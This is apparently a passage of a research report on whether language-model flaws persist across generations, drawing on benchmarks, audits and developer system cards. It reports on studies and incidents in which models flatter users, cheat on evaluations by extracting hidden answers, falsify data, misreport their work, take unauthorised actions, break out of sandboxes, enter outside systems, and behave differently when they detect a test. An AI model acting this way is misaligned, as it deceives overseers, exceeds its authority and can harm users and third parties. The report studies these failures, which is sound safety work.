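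The newer model evidently had no more knowledge than the older one, so the improvement came from a change in when it answers. This suggests a targeted repair, because a general increase in ability would probably have raised accuracy too.

DeepSeek's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled from 28.3% with V3.2 to 55.2% with V4-Pro, its 2026 model. These scores don't establish whether hallucination fell, because accuracy doesn't distinguish false answers from abstentions. For example, if V3.2 abstained on half the questions and V4-Pro answered all of them, V3.2 would have given false answers to 21.7% of the questions and V4-Pro to 44.8%.

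In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less but that their remaining errors were harder to spot. It gives no rates to show that hallucinations have declined, but its examples support the claim that errors are harder to spot. They include several invented or misattributed quotations that got into a published book about AI and truth.

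### Measuring shared errors

If contemporary models from different companies make the same mistakes, the cause is probably something they share, such as public web text or the training objective. A customer may not avoid these mistakes by switching companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simple measure. They take the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and count how often the two picked the same wrong option. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers all questions, including those the models got right. It takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible:

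CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. On those 4, they would pick the same wrong option about a third of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3 questions in all. Now suppose both are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and they pick the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. Kim and colleagues' measure is 9/12, or 75%. The models agree on 81 questions, so CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45.

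| Two models, each 80% accurate | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 1.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Miss the same questions | 72 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.31 |
| Also pick the same wrong options | 72 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.45 |

The middle row shows why the choice of measure matters. If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to miss the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. CAPA counts these shared misses as similarity, while the measure of agreement on the wrong option does not. The example treats each model as certain of its choice. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so it treats a model split 51 to 49 between two options as close to one split 49 to 51.

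### Better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The chance rate was lower there because most of the questions had ten options.

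Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, because Meta had built one on the other, as developers often do with successive releases. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

They then estimated that, on the HuggingFace questions, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. On Helm, predicted agreement rose from 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas having the same developer added only 2 points.

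Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which corrects for accurate models agreeing more often by chance. They also suggest that even an architecture as different as Mamba may not be enough to prevent it. This is consistent with the matched pair that Sadi and colleagues tested, in which the Mamba model and the transformer failed on the same obscure questions, though not necessarily with the same false answers. In Kim and colleagues' data, a different architecture usually means a different version of the transformer, so we can infer little from the 8-point effect about a more radical change.

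Part of the trend could come from the tests. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct option, and the benchmark will record this as a shared error. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Questions that strong models still get wrong may also have one especially tempting wrong option. Checking the shared errors by hand would show how much of the trend these explanations account for.

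Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted more answers from Qwen2.5-7B (71%) than from Llama 3.1 70B (67%), although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. These findings are a reason to be cautious about the under-10% failure rates that Opus 4.6 gave itself and its contemporaries.

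When employers use similar models, an applicant whom one model misjudges also can't count on another employer's model to correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Shared errors don't explain the whole difference, since some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

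### From shared errors to lasting ones

If companies with different engineers and training methods produce models with the same errors, one company's next model will probably have many of those errors too, because its training data and objective will usually be closer to its predecessor's than to a rival's. This inference can fail in several ways.

Errors can become more correlated across models even when most of the old flaws have disappeared, because the similarity measures describe only the errors that remain, not their number. Suppose two models from 2023 are each wrong on 40 of 100 questions. They are both wrong on 22 of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 10 of those 22, an agreement rate of 45%. Now suppose two models from 2026 are each wrong on 10 of the 100 questions. They are both wrong on 7 and pick the same wrong option on 5 of those 7, an agreement rate of 71%. The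 agreement rate is higher for the later models, although they give the same wrong answer on half as many questions.

Developers can also change a shared cause of errors at about the same time. Many companies added step-by-step reasoning within about a year of each other, and any error that reasoning removes would have been shared by all their models and then disappeared from all of them. Conversely, a flaw can last several generations in one company's models without appearing in anyone else's, as OpenAI's goblins did. Making the same question-by-question comparison between successive models in one series would show persistence directly. The leaderboards already store the individual answers needed for this.

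### Whether safety improves with capability

If safety scores rise with general capability, they should improve as new models replace old ones, even if no one aims to improve them, because each generation is usually more capable than the last. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, tested this across models by giving each one a single capability score, based on ordinary benchmarks, and checking how closely its safety scores followed. Scores on some safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, followed capability closely, but scores on others, including most tests of social bias, did not. The title refers to the risk that a developer will present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The finding is more encouraging for someone deciding whether to wait, because scores that follow capability will probably improve anyway.

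Later results make the earlier correlation harder to rely on. In Fan and colleagues' audit, TruthfulQA was the only one of the five tests on which scores fell on average, and BBQ, a bias test, improved most. This is roughly the opposite of what the 2024 pattern would predict. The models were small, the tests were non-standard, and Qwen's single large drop accounts for the fall in TruthfulQA, so these results don't show that the earlier correlation was wrong. But a correlation across many models at one time doesn't guarantee that the next model in a series will score higher.

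Huang and colleagues' search points to a weaker version of the 2024 pattern. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the error rate fell by 39% on questions that began from TruthfulQA and by 64% to 73% on those from the other three benchmarks. Truthfulness improved, but much less than knowledge and coding did. Mistral's models showed no such gap, so the difference may be specific to OpenAI's models or to the questions the search found.

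Whether more capable models are more reliable can depend on the conditions of the test. When Laban and colleagues gave complete instructions, more capable models were more consistent, with unreliability ranging from 49 points for Llama 3.1 8B down to 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions came in pieces over a conversation, greater capability brought almost no benefit in consistency. Unreliability was between 44 and 63 points for every model, and Gemini's was 50.

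## Flaws in deployed systems and the speed of repair

When a released model turns out to have a serious flaw, its developer sometimes publishes what went wrong, what it changed in training, and how the next model did on the same test. Developers and outside evaluators have published enough about three flaws to follow them from one model to the next: excessive agreement with users, cheating on tasks, and taking unauthorised actions.

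### Excessive agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more eager to please, a flaw known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by 29 April, and that OpenAI blamed post-training that gave too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will learn to agree, whatever its architecture.

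This flaw appeared without a change in the model's name. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already received five major updates since its launch. The rollback was quick because OpenAI only had to restore an older version, but any tendency to flatter in that version remained. OpenAI also promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

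It is hard to tell how much that helped, because OpenAI replaces a test with a harder one once its models have nearly mastered it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released on 3 September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations that tested for emotional reliance, a related problem. OpenAI gave both models the same test, so the comparison is fair, but a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still give way when a user insists on a wrong answer.

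Smaller open models were still sycophantic in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) and a later Anthropic study both targeted sycophancy for repair. The later study included a model only if its test scores left substantial room for improvement, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B qualified.

### Cheating on tasks

A model cheats when it exploits a fault in a test, or breaks the test's rules, instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looks for cheating when it measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated so much that the result depends on how one treats the cheating attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

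| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The second estimate is so uncertain because METR had no data for several of its long tasks after discarding the attempts. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. The flaw therefore also made it hard to tell how much more capable the new model was.

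METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Developers had known about the problem for over a year by then. Anthropic cites its experience with misalignment since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, as a reason for removing training tasks that reward cheating. METR's comparison between models isn't exact, because the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and METR can only count the cheating it detects. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that newer models had stopped cheating.

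Misbehavior fell sharply from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's tests. In one test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a security benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in a place the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that place in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Sol also misreported its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra.

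OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, but OpenAI says it built no training tasks to match the planted-answer test. OpenAI appears to have aimed the repair at a whole class of flaws, then checked it on unfamiliar cases.

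There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the fall. OpenAI warns that the test covered only two kinds of forbidden place. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of Apollo's samples at the two highest settings for reasoning effort. Apollo therefore does not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. METR had raised a similar concern in June. It was reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, and said that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

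### Acting without authorisation

Agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, sometimes take actions the user never approved, such as making a payment. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra. The last comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

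| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed programming tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Attacks outside systems in simulated security exercises (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

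The office tasks used realistic email, browsing and sales software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Retraining helped a great deal, but so did the much simpler repair of telling Sol when it had to stop and ask for approval. That instruction cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes by more than half, and a customer could have added it without waiting for Astra.

For the programming test, OpenAI took past requests from its own employees and had both models continue from the same point. With counts this small, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 flags, so the gap of 39 is probably real. But OpenAI's monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's violations. The office tasks are better evidence in this respect, because their results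 are based on what the models did.

AISI found the opposite trend. It gave the models difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and recorded how often they completed an attack on systems outside the exercise. Everything was simulated, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The measured rate rose through three successive models, starting from zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI ran fewer tests on that model. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since a stronger model can complete attacks that a weaker one would only attempt. Instructions again made a large difference. In AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

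OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, then did worse on the company's own tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse on two safety evaluations. The original press report did not name them, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was or whether the tests match those in the table. The model did improve by giving up on tasks less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which also reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, finds it difficult to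 balance this persistence against staying within scope.

Anthropic has run the same scenarios on more generations of models. It built the scenarios after discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that it had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. The table follows Anthropic's order. The first column of figures covers simulated security exercises that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The second covers attempts to escape a closed environment during ordinary programming work.

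| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to get out fell by almost three-quarters from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, while severely harmful actions in the security exercise became somewhat more common. Mythos 5 did much worse on that exercise than earlier models. Anthropic based the exercise partly on a real incident involving Mythos 5, which may exaggerate both how badly that model did and how much its successors improved. Anthropic also cautions that the rates depend on how its automated tester behaves, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the situation was a simulation.

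Another Anthropic measurement is good evidence that a flaw can decline without anyone trying to fix it. Biased reasoning, in which a model explains away a rule or a piece of evidence that stands in the way of its task, contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic ran 60 simulated conversations on each of 11 models and had a grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Mythos 5 interrupted the trend, averaging about 4. Anthropic had not been tracking this flaw closely before the incidents. It suspects that the improvement came from better reinforcement learning tasks and from training models to respect limits, so the improvement was probably a by-product of other repairs.

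### From discovery to repair

The published dates show that finding a flaw can take much longer than responding to it.

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April | Rollback from 28 April, fuller explanation on 2 May |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July 2026 | A week later | Two-week training pause, paused large run restarted on 28 August |
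| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters other organisations' systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | New tests, monitoring and training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope | Before release | Before 28 September 2026 | Release shelved, cause under investigation |

Fortune (2026) reports the week's delay in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI then increased monitoring of its agents. It says it also strengthened its alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended) and raised the standards that models must meet.

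The Opus 4.6 failure went unnoticed for about seven months, during which Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the failure. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Even then, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the worst of the four incidents. OpenAI found the cause of its models' goblin habit, but not until about four months after the first complaints.

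Rolling back a model or shelving a release can protect users before anyone understands the cause of a flaw. The GPT-4o response therefore looks like a faster repair than it was, because OpenAI still had to change how it used feedback before training another model.

### Automated repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied whether AI agents could carry out repairs themselves. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that performed badly enough to leave room for improvement.

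Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted the result to a separate scoring program. It could see its score and the other agents' results before trying again. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model and training on benchmark questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code.

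The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect result. Raising a benchmark score from 50% to 80%, for example, closes 60% of the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, not the 40% that an ordinary average would give. This prevented an agent from succeeding by fixing one narrow symptom. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

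For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every set of simulated conversations the researchers used as a final check. But these reductions were partial. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% in one comparison and 29% in another.

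To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, the human figure was 20%.

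Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, since only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results. The winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates its score. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents the human ideas as starting points, those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

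The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200. The $960 excludes the cost of the processors used to train and test the models.

The repairs may have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check would reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not moderate damage. Some agents also cheated while repairing other models. The researchers confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. In most of them, an agent reran an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

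Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had some initial alignment training but lacked most of the usual amount. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the automated test that produced these scores, while Anthropic trained the released model for many other purposes too.

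### Whether repairs arrive in time and last

The case for waiting depends on repair being slower than replacement, which now looks doubtful for flaws that already have a good test. If a developer releases a model every ten weeks and can repair a known flaw in two days, it could repeat the repair on every model, and users would be exposed to the flaw only about 3% of the time. In the earlier worked comparison, patching every model did better than waiting even when each patch took half a month.

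This calculation assumes that someone knows about the flaw on the first day. A two-day repair would not have helped users of Opus 4.6 if Anthropic needed seven months to notice the problem. Automated researchers also need a benchmark to improve on, and new or rare failures may not have one. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because testing each attempted repair would require long runs. Those failures may well matter most as agents take on longer tasks. Faster repair therefore weakens the case for waiting mainly when people already know how to measure the flaw.

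A successful repair may not carry over to the next model. Chen and colleagues showed that a method could work again on a larger model, so at least some of the knowledge carries over. But they did not test whether a repaired model stays repaired after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial developer might well do next.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 describes a repair that the company chose to leave out of the released model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It released the version without them, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, when its average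 score for biased reasoning was about 5.2, and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and has expanded them for later models. OpenAI faced much the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within limits. Customers will presumably keep wanting agents that finish the job, so developers will face this trade-off again with each new model, whatever its architecture.

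## Why published studies lag behind, and what study would settle the question

Developers can measure the effect of a repair within days, but outside researchers often need months to publish a result, and by then the model they tested may have a successor. A company that looks up a flaw in published research therefore has to guess whether current models still have it. Several recent audits have measured how old the evidence is, but none reran the original tests, so they can't show whether newer models still have the flaws.

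### How far behind the studies are

The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, and used a DeepSeek model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test, using their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers it could score. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

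The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the tests. For the other papers, they generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay, and falls to 3.83 if they assume a full year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, but researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully.

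Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The audit counted 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5. The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption about dates. This is good evidence that studies lag behind, but much weaker evidence that they lag by ten points.

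The lag is also growing, by about 4 points a year in this audit. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the lag in time and found a similar trend. It collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract to the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

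Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if medical researchers had kept using the mix of models they used in 2023. The field's switch to newer models offset about 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tended to use old models. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter earlier for the median preprint. The choice of model seems to explain this lag more than the length of trials does. About 62% of the trials tested a model from a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind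 than other studies, though that group included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

Scientists move on from old models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them. Many papers mention a model only as background, so the study used GPT-4.1-mini to identify papers whose research had used the model. It defined a model's lifespan as the time its annual use stayed above half its peak. Among 57 models whose use had already peaked, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released four years after another would have a lifespan about 65% shorter.

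A recent model was included in that calculation only if its use had peaked by the end of 2025, which biases the result toward short lifespans. Trišović tested for this by requiring a longer period of observation, and the trend weakened only modestly. These findings support the claim that models change fast, but a model's successor may still have the same flaws.

### What an old result can still show

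A reader can't tell from a test's age whether newer models still have the flaw it found. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." ChatGPT's answers in 2023 and 2024 often drifted off topic, and newer models had almost stopped doing this. But models still struggled with instructions spread over several messages after a major generation change.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The age of the models tested is therefore no more reason to dismiss reports of failure than reports of success. A trial that found an old model safe may provide little evidence about its successor.

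Old studies also can't include flaws that appeared later. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified problems that users reported with open-source models. For the original Qwen, 59.6% of 245 reports concerned crashes and 20.8% concerned incorrect behaviour. For Qwen2.5, 40.1% of 247 reports concerned incorrect behaviour, about twice as many as before. This doesn't show that Qwen2.5 behaved worse, because people may notice wrong answers only once the software stops crashing. But a study that tracked only complaints about the first model would have missed much of what troubled users of the later one.

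Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates the age of the tested model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the technology has changed. A ranking of models can be out of date within weeks, while a finding about how students come to trust a chatbot may hold for years. Claims about error patterns are harder to place, because a pattern can persist even when the score improves. OpenAI's o1, for example, made far fewer errors than earlier models but still did better when the correct answer was probable text.

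Iacono also audited 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor, but only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the sample by hand, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

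Iacono recommends choosing a small set of important cases in advance and rerunning them when a successor appears. If the other 32 papers had included such reruns, readers would have direct evidence on whether those findings still held. These reruns would still not have been a fair test of the turnover view, because people write papers about the flaws that interest them and rerun the cases they happen to have.

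### Errors that updates bring back

Research on model updates suggests that the earlier worked comparison was too optimistic in assuming that a flaw never returns once a new model has removed it. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that they were also common in language models, even after very slight changes in training.

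*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In another question, Judy teaches five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right total, $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which counts one weekday instead of five. The researchers had turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so a customer who left it on might not have seen these errors.

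Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty explained only some of the flips, so testers can't catch them all by watching the questions it barely got right. No other warning sign worked best for every task and update.

Researchers calculate negative flip rates in two ways, so the figures need careful reading. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its successor gets 6 of those wrong but answers 16 others correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the 6 new errors by all 100 questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%. Sheng and Lu divide by only the 60 questions the old model got right, which gives 10%. The overall failure rate still falls from 40% to 30%, so individual errors can return while that kind of flaw becomes less common.

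Whole classes can get worse too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared their grades with human ones. One prompt asked directly for a grade, and another first asked how well the passage answered a set of questions. The table shows how often five generations of Qwen matched the human grade exactly on one of the two data sets.

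| Model | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 26.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.9% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1% | 56.4% |

With the question-based prompt, the score fell sharply in Qwen3 and recovered in the next generation. A tester who compared only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 would have seen an improvement and missed the drop. With the direct prompt, the same tester would have seen a large decline. The two prompts also gave opposite results for OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-based one.

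To check for random variation, Yu and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Flash models three times, and the average scores barely changed. The collapse in Qwen3 is therefore too large to be explained by this variation between runs. But the check covered averages, so it doesn't show how many individual grades would change between runs.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in over 60% of cases for some updates and tasks, although in summarisation even a slight fall in score could count as a flip. Flips were more common when the new model was only a little better than the old one. The researchers trained a small added component that reduced flips while mostly keeping the gains, which suggests that developers can treat flips as a separate flaw and repair them.

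Poor comparisons can also make a newer model look worse than its predecessor when it isn't. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 showed less restraint than Opus 4.6 in giving advice to people who wanted emotional support. That result came from only four shared scenarios. When the researchers tested both models on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 did better. GPT-5's decline on the same measure held up in a test of 30 scenarios. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the newest of three Llama releases got the direction of a relationship right for 10 of 14 pairs of survey measures, compared with 13 for each older release. A difference of three pairs is too small to show that the newest release is worse.

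### The study that is missing

To settle whether AI flaws disappear or persist as architectures and training data change, a study would follow many classes of flaw through several generations of models. The researchers would have to choose the classes, the tests and the standard for counting a flaw as removed before they saw any results.

The proposed study could start its list of flaws from *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which identified 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations of language models and grouped them by subject. Reasoning was the largest subject, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. These subjects reflect what interests researchers, so the proposed study should add classes of flaw from user complaints and incident reports, then draw its sample at random from the combined pool. Random sampling would prevent a sceptic from filling the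 list with flaws that look permanent, or an optimist from filling it with ones that are already fading. For each class, the researchers would record the suspected cause, such as the training objective or a particular kind of data.

Published test items can enter the training data, as may have happened with the prompts in the image bet. For each class, the study therefore needs a rule for producing new, private items of similar difficulty. The testers should give each new batch to both the old and new models, because otherwise an easier batch would look like progress. They should also retire an item after sending it to a commercial model, since the developer could have kept a copy.

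If a model passes 300 independent items, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. With 100 classes and two settings, this comes to 60,000 answers per model. The study of instructions spread over several messages used more than 200,000 conversations, so this scale is feasible, though people would need to check a sample of the grading.

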